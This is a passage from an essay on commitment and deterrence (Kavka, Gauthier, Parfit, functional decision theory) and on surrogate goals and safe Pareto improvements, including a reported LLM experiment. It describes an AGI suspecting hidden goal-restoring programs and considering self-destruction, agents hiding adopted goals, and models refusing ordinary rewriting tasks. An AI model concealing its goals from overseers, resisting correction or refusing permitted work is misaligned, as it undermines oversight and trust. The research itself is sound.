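This protection depends on what the agent has come to want. Suppose a trustee gets 2 from keeping a promise and 4 from breaking it, but breaking it also brings guilt that reduces the 4 to 1. If the trustee only wants to avoid the unpleasant feeling, it can take a pill that prevents guilt, break the promise and get the full 4. If it wants to keep its promises for their own sake, the pill is useless to it, because taking it would lead to a broken promise. An agent that wants its conscience to last should therefore acquire the goal of keeping promises as well as the feeling of guilt.

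An agent that has adopted a new goal may go to great lengths to stop a hidden program from restoring the old one. In the story that opens their paper, Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that has come to care about people and suspects that its earlier self planted false memories to conceal such a program. The AGI briefly considers destroying itself as a precaution, then decides the risk is too small to justify doing so.

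### Reversal, drift and renegotiation

Some agents will plan from the start to change their preferences back. If an attack would trigger the reversal, the commitment would not deter anyone who foresaw this. A reversal on a fixed date weakens the commitment less, but anyone who knows the date can wait for it. The drug in Parfit's robbery works even though it soon wears off, because the police are on their way and the robber has no time to wait.

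Preferences can also fade unintentionally. Suppose a taste for revenge has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, and attackers can't tell whether it has. They hold off as long as they think the chance of retaliation is above 37.5 percent. The chance that the taste has survived is 39 percent after nine years but 35 percent after ten, so they then attack. A defender whose taste has survived will retaliate and end with a payoff of -6 by its original preferences. To prevent this, it needs to give attackers new evidence of its taste for revenge before the tenth year.

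A further risk of delegation is that the parties to the contract can agree to cancel it. Suppose the defender promises a delegate a bonus of 4 for retaliating. After an attack, retaliation would achieve nothing and reduce the defender's payoff by 2, on top of the bonus. The defender can instead pay the delegate the same 4 to do nothing, which leaves the delegate no worse off and saves the defender 2. An attacker that expects them to make this deal will attack.

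Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, showed that a contract can still work as a commitment if one party has private information when they renegotiate. Suppose half the delegates don't mind fighting, the other half find it a hardship worth 3, and only the delegate knows which kind he is. A willing delegate will want the full bonus of 4 to stand down, while a reluctant one will settle for 1, because that is all he would gain from the bonus after the hardship of fighting.

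If the defender offers 4, every delegate accepts and the defender ends with -8. If it offers 1, it ends with -5 when the delegate is reluctant and -10 when he is willing and retaliates, for an average of -7.5. The defender therefore offers 1, and half of all attacks lead to retaliation. An attacker that foresees this expects -1 from attacking, so it does not attack.

In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2012) studied secret contracts that the parties can renegotiate. They found that renegotiation narrows the range of outcomes delegation can support, but that hiring a delegate still helps in a large class of games.

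An agent that has changed its own preferences has no delegate to renegotiate with, but the attacker may be able to bargain with the agent itself. A defender with a taste for revenge worth 3 gains only 1 by retaliating, while the attacker loses 8. If the attacker can pay compensation, it can offer slightly more than 1 after the attack, and the defender will accept. The attacker keeps nearly 2 of its gain of 3, so the taste doesn't deter it. To deter such an attacker, the taste must be worth more than 5, so that the defender would demand more compensation than the attacker gained. A taste worth between 5 and 6 does this and still leaves the defender preferring peace.

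### The price of durability

A lasting preference also applies to cases that nobody had in mind when the agent adopted it. Suppose a vengeful defender deters ten attacks, which gains it 40 by its original preferences. It then acquires a neighbour with powerful allies, and retaliating against this neighbour would leave it with -40 instead of -6. If the neighbour attacks by mistake, a defender with a taste for revenge worth 5.5 will not retaliate, because retaliating would give it -34.5 and not retaliating gives it -4. A defender that wants revenge whatever the consequences will retaliate and lose 36 by its original preferences, as much as it gained by deterring nine of the ten attacks.

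A limited taste is safer than an unlimited one, but an agent can only choose the right limit if it knows roughly what payoffs to expect. If the neighbour had been able to offer more for forgiveness, or had gained more from attacking, 5.5 might have been too little.

The form of the preference matters as well as its strength. Miller and colleagues discuss Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a small payment and threatens an astronomical punishment that he almost certainly can't carry out. An agent that weighs harms by their probability may pay even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can. It could protect itself by coming to want revenge on such muggers, which would have no effect until one appeared. It could also stop caring about the improbable disasters they threaten. But an agent that stopped caring about improbable disasters too broadly would neglect real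 risks that nobody was using as a threat.

### Wanting to want something

People plainly can't acquire just any preference they choose, although we have assumed so far that an agent can. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) helps explain why. A billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you then drink it. Kavka rules out the obvious solutions. You can't plan to form the intention and drop it after the midnight deadline, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids giving yourself a separate reason to drink, such as signing away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis. You end up gritting your teeth and repeating that you will drink the toxin.

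Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people gave themselves, you could intend to drink the toxin at will. But you have a million reasons to intend to drink it and none to drink it. In his view, you can't intend whatever you like regardless of your reasons, just as you can't believe whatever you like regardless of the evidence. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely but not universally agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

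Kavka mentions that someone who takes pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves might be able to form the intention to drink the toxin. Their preference for keeping such promises gives them a reason to drink it. For the rest of us, the difficulty becomes acquiring that pride, which we can't do by midnight.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the enemy would learn of it through leaks or spies. But retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if it were attacked. Kavka argues that it would be right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong, because the intention would probably prevent the attack and nobody would be harmed.

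However, a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it can't intend to do something it believes it would have conclusive reasons not to do. A vengeful agent could, so Kavka concludes that a good agent may have a duty to corrupt itself by becoming someone who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. He notes that earlier writers had suggested handing control of retaliation to a vengeful person or an automatic machine, and he adds the option of handing it to the defender's own future self.

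The agent can't become this future self by an act of will, so it has to start a process that will change its values from outside, such as a re-education programme. Kavka compares the agent to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. The risk is also unusual, like that of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang and may become a person who kills on purpose. This differs from the risk of killing a pedestrian by accident when driving too fast to the hospital.

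One objection is that an agent's attempt to change its own preferences would probably fail, so it would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that it can do both. Suppose a bluff deters an attack 80 percent of the time, while a real change of heart always does, but the agent has only a 10 percent chance of achieving one. An agent that tries to change and bluffs if it fails will deter the attack 82 percent of the time. If millions of lives are at stake, the extra 2 percentage points matter a great deal. A similar argument suggests, uncomfortably, that a nation already willing to retaliate may have a duty not to reform.

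Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can be justified in sacrificing their moral integrity, because doing what is justified preserves that integrity. Kavka answers that an act can be right and still make the person who does it morally worse later. He admits our feelings about such a person are mixed, and suspects we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to corrupt himself and failed.

Philosophers have long recommended indirect methods of this kind for changing beliefs. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to take holy water and have masses said, as believers do, until faith came by habit. Jon Elster, who discusses this advice in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), thought that someone who decides to believe something must also forget the decision, since it is hard to go on believing what you know you talked yourself into. Preferences may be easier to change in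 this respect, because a man who took up running to learn to like it can enjoy it while remembering why he started.

People may also do something similar without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests that someone offered the million dollars might indulge a fear of being jinxed if they took the money and didn't drink. The fear would make it easy to intend to drink, but it is hard to adopt as a plan because it would not help anyone who recognized it as superstition.

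### Gauthier, Parfit and the failed threat

Suppose a defender has formed the intention to retaliate, and the attacker strikes anyway. If the defender has acquired a taste for revenge, retaliating is what it now most wants to do. Philosophers disagree about whether retaliating is rational for a defender whose preferences haven't changed, and who retaliates only because it had good reason to form the intention.

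In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that this defender acts rationally. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), an agent may maximise its expected payoff by intending an act even though performing the act would not maximise it. The intention is then rational, and on Gauthier's view that makes the act rational too. If one attacker in ten strikes regardless, for example, a defender that intends to retaliate averages -0.6, while one that doesn't gets -4. The intention is worth forming, so Gauthier would have called it rational to retaliate against the one attacker who can't be deterred.

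David Lewis took the opposite view in *Devil's Bargains*. He thought it could be right to form a deterrent intention but wrong to fulfil it. He added that forming it might be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky.

In Parfit's best-known argument against Gauthier's position, from *Reasons and Persons*, you and I live on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You have a bomb that could destroy the island, and you turn yourself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats. By threatening to set off the bomb, you make me your slave. I can escape only by becoming someone who always ignores threats. It is rational for me to make this change because you would then have nothing to gain by threatening me, so it is very likely to free me.

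Then, by bad luck, you forget for a moment that I have changed, and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I know that you will do it, but I act on my new disposition and refuse, and we both die. Parfit thinks my refusal was obviously irrational, even though it was rational for me to become someone who would refuse. A disposition is valuable partly because of its effects on other people, and those effects don't count in favor of an act that comes too late to produce them.

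### Gauthier's second thoughts

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) answers an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. He grants that the objector's position is consistent, but on that position a rational agent would sometimes have to outwit its own rationality to do well. Gauthier thinks a theory of rationality should avoid this if it can. He proposes judging ways of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes when it uses them, including the opportunities they open up. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

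The disagreement depends on whether acts have a standard of success independent of deliberation. Parfit's side assumes they do, so an act can be the best available however the agent came to choose it, as a belief can be true or false however the believer arrived at it. Someone might then have good reason to deliberate badly, just as someone might have good reason to hold a false belief. Gauthier denies that acts have such a standard.

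Gauthier therefore thinks it is rational to drink Kavka's toxin. Suppose the billionaire would accept a machine as proof of your intention. You would spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and in the morning a timer would release the toxin. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. He argues that it must be better still to make up your mind to drink and spend the night in comfort. His opponents can agree and still deny that anyone who thinks clearly in the morning has a reason to drink.

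But an agent shouldn't keep every commitment. By Gauthier's test, you should keep a commitment if you expect to do better by keeping it than you would have done if you had never made one. In the trust game, a trustee who keeps its promise gets 2, compared with 0 if it had promised nothing, so it should keep the promise, even if it could have struck a better bargain. Similarly, a buyer who offers $100 for something worth more than that to him should pay the $100, even if the seller would have taken $50. If buyers thought it rational to back out of any offer that later seemed too generous, sellers would not trust them.

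Threats fail the same test, because a defender that retaliates after an attack gets -6, but would have got -4 if it had made no threat. Gauthier concludes that retaliating would be irrational, and that a rational defender who knows this can't sincerely threaten to retaliate. He accepts that this undercuts his 1984 defence of deterrence. The time to keep a promise comes only after the agent has got the benefit it expected from making it, but the time to carry out a threat comes only if the threat has failed. By then the agent has learned that making the threat was a mistake.

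The test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, you get 5 if your neighbour doesn't help you. If he does and you help him in return, you have an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. The average is 6.4, so it seems worth promising to return his help. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise will leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so under the test you should break it. Your neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if he helps you and you return the favour, and nothing if you don't. He knows you will break the promise one time in five, so he expects only 8 from helping you and refuses.

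Gauthier solves this by applying the test to a whole policy. Suppose a defender adopts a policy of retaliation and faces three potential attackers. Two hold back and one strikes. Retaliating leaves the defender with a total of -6, while having no policy would have left it with -12. Retaliating is therefore rational, even though the threat failed to deter the third attacker. If retaliating left the defender with -40, the policy would need to have deterred at least ten other attacks, or be expected to. An "apocalyptic threat", which would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed, can't pass the test, because no benefits from the rest of the policy would make up for the disaster. Gauthier adds that threats might have no place among fully rational people, who would adopt policies of resisting them.

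A change of preferences has no such limit. A defender that wants revenge badly enough will carry out even an apocalyptic threat, so it can make such a threat credibly. It can therefore deter some attackers that a defender following Gauthier's test could not, but it risks the disaster that the test is meant to exclude.

Johanna Thoma raises a different problem in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Agents judge which way of deliberating serves them best by their own preferences, which stay constant in the trust game but change in cases of temptation. Suppose you plan to watch one episode of a series in your coffee break and then go back to work, but after the first episode you want to watch a second. Without a resolution to stop, you would have foreseen this and watched nothing, which is worse than watching one episode even by your present preferences. Stopping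 therefore passes Gauthier's test. But by those same preferences, a way of deliberating that let you watch both would be better still.

Thoma's argument applies to a defender that planned to retaliate while it was vengeful but is no longer vengeful. The plan served preferences that the defender no longer has, and it is hard to see why they should have any authority over it now. Thoma describes this as the worry that the "dead hand of the past" might control what we do. An agent that relies on a plan to preserve a commitment after its preferences have drifted back would have to answer this worry.

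### Keeping a plan without changing preferences

An agent that can hold to a plan gets the benefits of commitment without changing its preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this possibility, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Most theorists assume that a rational agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts what it will want later and chooses now on that basis. A sophisticated trustee with no conscience foresees that it would break its promise, so it can't sincerely make one and gets 0. A resolute trustee chooses the best plan it could follow to the end, which is to promise and keep its word, and then follows it. It gets 2, though it would still prefer to take 4 when the time comes.

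The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McClennen, like Gauthier, thinks drinking the toxin is rational if you did well to plan to drink it. Many philosophers take this as evidence that McClennen's theory is wrong. Mele (1996) criticises both men's solutions in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. Michael Bratman also thinks that rational agents should usually stick to their plans, but he considers how they will feel about it at the end. People would come to regret giving in to every temptation to spend their savings, but they would not regret taking the million dollars and leaving the toxin undrunk. Bratman and Gauthier disagree about whether to drink it.

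Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a conclusion similar to McClennen's by a different argument in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would lead to the best results. Anyone who has predicted the agent accurately has in effect worked out the same output, so the agent should choose as if it were settling both the prediction and the act.

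In the attack game, suppose that with probability *m* the attacker correctly works out how the defender would respond, and otherwise attacks without considering the response. The payoffs are then the same as when the defender has a taste for revenge that attackers recognise with probability *m*, so retaliating is the better output if *m* is above 1/3.

To trust an agent that has changed its preferences, others have to see what it wants. A resolute agent wants the same things as an unreliable one, so others have to see whether it keeps to its plans. Under functional decision theory, a defender should retaliate only if the attacker's prediction depends on how the defender actually decides. An attacker that merely assumes all defenders are calm will attack regardless of what this defender decides, so the defender gains nothing by striking back.

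William MacAskill attacked the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case much like Parfit's coconut. You must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in it if she expected you to take the right one. You can see the bomb, and she has left a note saying that she expected you to go right. Functional decision theory still implies that you should take the left box and burn to death, because agents who would do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this is absurd when you can see the bomb. He also argues that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the same procedure as you, since one physical process can count as carrying out many different calculations. If he is right, it may be unclear in some cases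 what the theory implies you should do.

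## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

An agent that enjoys revenge or hates giving in can still suffer badly if someone threatens it anyway and follows through. A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats that other measures fail to prevent. The agent adds a goal that is worthless by its original preferences and comes to care about it as much as it cares about the things a threatener might otherwise attack. If threateners aim at the added goal, carrying out the threat does no harm by the original preferences.

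Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent future suffering, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published the first account of it a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) describes a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. An extortionist can get money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead, and makes it when she refuses to pay, she will be horrified but will still be alive.

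Baumann thinks that people would find it hard to change themselves in this way and that the idea suits advanced AI systems better. He suggests that anger at flag burning might be a human example, with the flag standing in for the country, but calls this debatable.

### From hostile advertising to burnt money

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a more everyday example. A business owner lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the owner leaves the local market. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

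1. Before any threat, the owner makes his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.
2. He lets her verify this.
3. She threatens to burn $100. This would cost her the same as the advertisements and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
4. If the agent gives in, she gets the market, as she would have before. If it refuses and she carries out her threat, she has lost $100 and the owner is unharmed.

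Suppose the market is worth 5 to each of them, the advertisements would cost the owner 20, and carrying out either threat would cost the rival 1.

| Outcome | Rival | Owner, if she threatens to advertise | Owner, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent gives in | 5 | -5 | -5 |
| Agent refuses, rival follows through | -1 | -20 | 0 |

If the agent gives in to 70 percent of threats of either kind, and the rival always follows through when it refuses, her expected payoff is 3.2 from either threat. The owner loses 9.5 on average when the rival threatens to advertise, but only 3.5 when the rival threatens to burn money. Under its adopted preferences, the agent still counts the loss from the threat to burn money as 9.5, so it gives in as often as before.

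An agent that refuses every threat could do even better if this policy deters enough threateners. If a share *q* of them carry out their threats anyway, the owner loses 20*q* on average, as with indifference to harm. Refusing is therefore better than a surrogate goal that attracts every threat only if *q* is below 17.5 percent.

A policy of refusal deprives the rival of the 3.2 she expected, so she has a reason to stop the owner from adopting it. Baumann points out that she might punish him for trying, and that she would target his original goals, because those are all he cares about while deciding. A surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, so she has no reason to prevent it. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and then considering tougher policies, since any punishment for those would fall on the surrogate.

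The owner could also pay the rival a fixed sum to leave him alone. But he would have to estimate what she expected to gain by threatening him, and she would have a reason to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate.

### What to care about

A badly chosen surrogate goal can cause trouble even when nobody makes a threat. An agent that hates money being burned might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes in protest. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because such spheres almost never occur naturally. The agent could also adopt a dormant goal, which makes it dislike the sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat. It would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is as hard for this agent as for Miller and colleagues' blackmail-hating agent.

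The surrogate should also be unrelated to the original goals. If the woman in Baumann's example had chosen preventing murder as her surrogate, a threat to kill her would have attacked both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, an extortionist might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann's partial remedy is to make her dislike of the sphere grow without limit as the sphere gets larger. An extortionist could then raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere, and would have less need to threaten her life.

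Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the original preferences. For example, the owner's agent could come to hate the rival giving $100 to the owner's favourite charity. The owner would then benefit if the rival carried out a threat to do so. Baumann thinks this version is especially brittle, because without a reliable trigger the agent would oppose good outcomes in ordinary life.

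### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal that works as intended is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how a game is played that leaves no party worse off than under the original play, whatever that play would have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil.

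Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade a country without one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim -5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, and commissions left to themselves will always raise one. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | With armies | Without armies | Without armies, as the commissions must value it |
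|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | -3, -3 | 1, 1 | -3, -3 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do. If each expects the other side to back down, each expects a payoff of 2 and will reject a compromise worth 1. But both can agree to tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The commissions then face the payoffs in the last column, which are the same as those in the first, so they should make the same demands as before. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of -3, and all other outcomes stay the same.

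In the game's mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. A parliament can see that the instructions won't leave it worse off even if it doesn't know these odds.

Each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. Programs that read each other's code could enforce this condition.

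Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that a commission never chooses an action if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing these inferior actions doesn't affect the commissions' choices. The second is that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The first assumption may fail if the commissions meet repeatedly or can make further commitments of their own.

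The second is more doubtful for human commissioners, who might make bolder demands because they would know that an unarmed clash was harmless. If both always demanded the desert, each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 under the old instructions would then be worse off, so the change would no longer be safe. To keep it safe, the commissioners must dislike an unarmed clash as much as a war, perhaps because their pay depends on avoiding one.

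### When only one side changes

A safe Pareto improvement sometimes requires only one side to change its instructions, which matters because a threatener is unlikely to coordinate its instructions with its target. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot does better by stealing from the resource, whatever the second does, so the second guards it closely, which slows both robots down.

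The first player forbids its robot to steal. The second robot then does better by relaxing its guard, and both robots get more done. But the first robot might now choose a different project, because the new payoffs differ from the old ones by more than a change of scale. The first player prevents this by telling its robot to value each outcome as it would have valued the corresponding outcome with theft. The first player's payoff comes first in each pair.

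| Projects | Theft and close guarding | Honest use and free access | First robot's instructed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| Both on project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| First on 1, second on 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| First on 2, second on 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |

The second player's payoffs all rise by 1, so its robot faces the same choice of project as before. Both players gain, whichever pair of projects the robots would have chosen.

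### The price of safety

Insisting on safety can rule out deals that would be good on average. Suppose that without a deal, one player gets 4 and the other gets nothing, and each player is equally likely to get the 4. A deal that gave both players 3 would raise each player's average from 2 to 3. But it isn't safe, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

Many games also have no safe Pareto improvement of the kind Oesterheld and Conitzer first described, and finding one in a large game can take a lot of computation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes an approach in which players choose symbolic moves and commit to real actions and payments that depend on those moves.

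In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, each player gets -9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second would never choose to, because swerving is always better. Both players agree that if the first player's symbolic move is to dare and the second's is to swerve, the second will really concede and the first will pay the second 3. The first still gets 5, while the second gets 3 instead of 1. Similar arrangements raise the payoffs from mutual swerving to 4 each and from mutual daring to -2 each, and the symbolic game keeps the structure of the original. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

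### Would agents agree to take part?

The parliaments in the desert example don't try to estimate what their commissions will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether agents who do have such estimates would still take part. Each agent submits a program that can read the other agent's program. A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. If both programs renegotiate, they compute what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both rules select the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they act on their defaults.

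For example, two AI assistants must choose one of three times for a meeting. The first is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. When each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, renegotiation programs could switch both to the third time, which gives each employer 1.

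DiGiovanni and colleagues show that an agent need not worry that offering to renegotiate will weaken its bargaining position, as long as it is certain that others won't punish the offer. This means that when no renegotiation takes place, others treat its program exactly as they would treat its default. The agent then never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its program, because it does at least as well as before if both sides name the same improvement and gets what it would have got anyway if they don't.

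The agents still have to agree on an improvement, which could restart the original argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes that can depend on the other program. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. Under similar assumptions, agents are willing to accept enough outcomes that each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each employer a payoff of 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that agents may do no better than this.

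The argument compares a default program with the same program plus renegotiation, but an agent that expects to renegotiate might choose a tougher default. If disagreement leads to the third time instead of no meeting, an assistant that insists on its employer's favourite gets 3 if the other assistant yields and 1 otherwise. An assistant that yields never gets more than 1. Both may therefore insist, and an employer who would have got 3 without renegotiation will then get only 1. A surrogate goal avoids this problem if the agent really dislikes the harmless outcome as much as the harmful one, because it then has no reason to become bolder.

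### Surrogate goals in language models

In an experiment published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Its ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost.

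They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples, so that it learned to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
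- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The steps took place in separate conversations, so the model made the final decision without the surrogate threat in its context. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless.

They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Their main measure was the squared difference between how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat after it, averaged across scenarios. If a model gave in to the ordinary threat in 14 of 20 responses and to the surrogate threat in 10 of 20, the squared difference for that scenario would be 0.04, before a correction for sampling error.

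Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The ranking was the same across the tested models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. However, only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, nobody had made a threat, but a model could still prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed how often models did so by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when models reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

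The three-step method and fine-tuning barely changed responses to ordinary threats and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but did not lower GPT-4's scores.

These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could run its own advertisements in response to a rival's, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for burnt money. Most importantly, the experiment measured how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it.

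### Whether threateners would go along

A threatener has good reason to doubt a surrogate goal, because the business owner would do best to fake it, like a calm defender who feigns anger. An agent that sincerely adopts the goal also has a reason to hide it afterwards, since a rival who doesn't know about the goal can't threaten it. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it. He hopes that advanced AI systems will be able to check one another's goals by simulation, or that designers will build in surrogate goals from the start.

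If the rival doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, or has never heard of it, she will still threaten to advertise. The agent still cares about the advertisements and responds as it always did, so the owner is no worse off than he would be without the surrogate goal. This is an advantage over indifference to harm, which can leave the owner much worse off when threateners don't notice it.

A rival who does believe in the goal will still compare the two threats. Suppose the owner tries to save money by having his agent give in to only 60 percent of surrogate threats, but still to 70 percent of ordinary ones. The rival then expects 2.6 from threatening to burn money and 3.2 from threatening to advertise, so she threatens to advertise. Taking surrogate threats less seriously can therefore benefit the owner only if the rival doesn't find out.

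If the agent treats both threats equally, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. If it gives in to 65 percent of them, the rival expects 2.9 from advertising and prefers to burn money. But the owner's average loss from a threatener who ignores the surrogate rises from 9.5 to 10.25. Since he saves 6 each time a threatener switches to the surrogate, he is better off than with no surrogate if more than one threatener in nine switches.

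The owner may not know how much carrying out each threat would help or hurt the rival. Advertisements might bring her customers or damage her reputation. Baumann raised this problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) and modeled it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

Suppose advertising costs every rival 1, but burning the money costs half of them 0.5 and the other half 1.5. If the agent gives in to 70 percent of either kind of threat, the second group will keep threatening to advertise. The agent can get them to switch to the surrogate by giving in to just over 72 percent of surrogate threats. But the first group then expects about 3.5 from a threat instead of 3.2, so extortion becomes more rewarding for that group.

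### More threats, but less harm

A surrogate goal that makes threats more attractive may also lead to more of them. In the original example, the owner loses 9.5 from an ordinary threat and 3.5 from a surrogate one, so he benefits unless he receives more than about 2.7 times as many threats as before. That limit would be lower if he lost more by giving in or if the original threat did less harm.

The greatest danger is that a surrogate could attract threats from people who would otherwise have made none. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, which could make threatening to create a platinum sphere more attractive. Suppose the risk of prosecution lowers the expected payoff of an ordinary threat by 4. The rival would then expect -0.8 from threatening and would leave the owner alone. If a threat to burn money carries no such risk, she expects 3.2 and makes the threat. The owner then loses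 3.5 on average instead of nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons why extortion is fairly rare. A threat that harms nobody is less likely to provoke retaliation.

Giving in to surrogate threats also rewards extortionists and may encourage others. Baumann accepts that his proposal doesn't solve this problem. He wants the surrogate to be neither more nor less attractive to threaten than the original goal, but the costs of both threats may change. Advances in mining, for example, could make platinum spheres cheap. He therefore suggests a rule that selects a different surrogate as circumstances change.

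Other people's goals complicate the choice further. The woman's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, an extortionist may prefer to threaten her life and pressure them all at once. If they all adopt the same one, some may have to respond to threats that would once have concerned only the others. Baumann thinks agents would need to match surrogates to goals so that their interests overlapped as much as before, and he doesn't know how they would coordinate on this.

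The agent may also want to protect its new goal. Once it hates platinum spheres, the reason that led it to adopt a surrogate for its life also applies to the spheres. If threateners will switch only to a slightly more attractive target, each new surrogate will increase what they can extort. The agent might also remove its aversion to spheres to avoid being exploited, which would expose its original goals to threats again.

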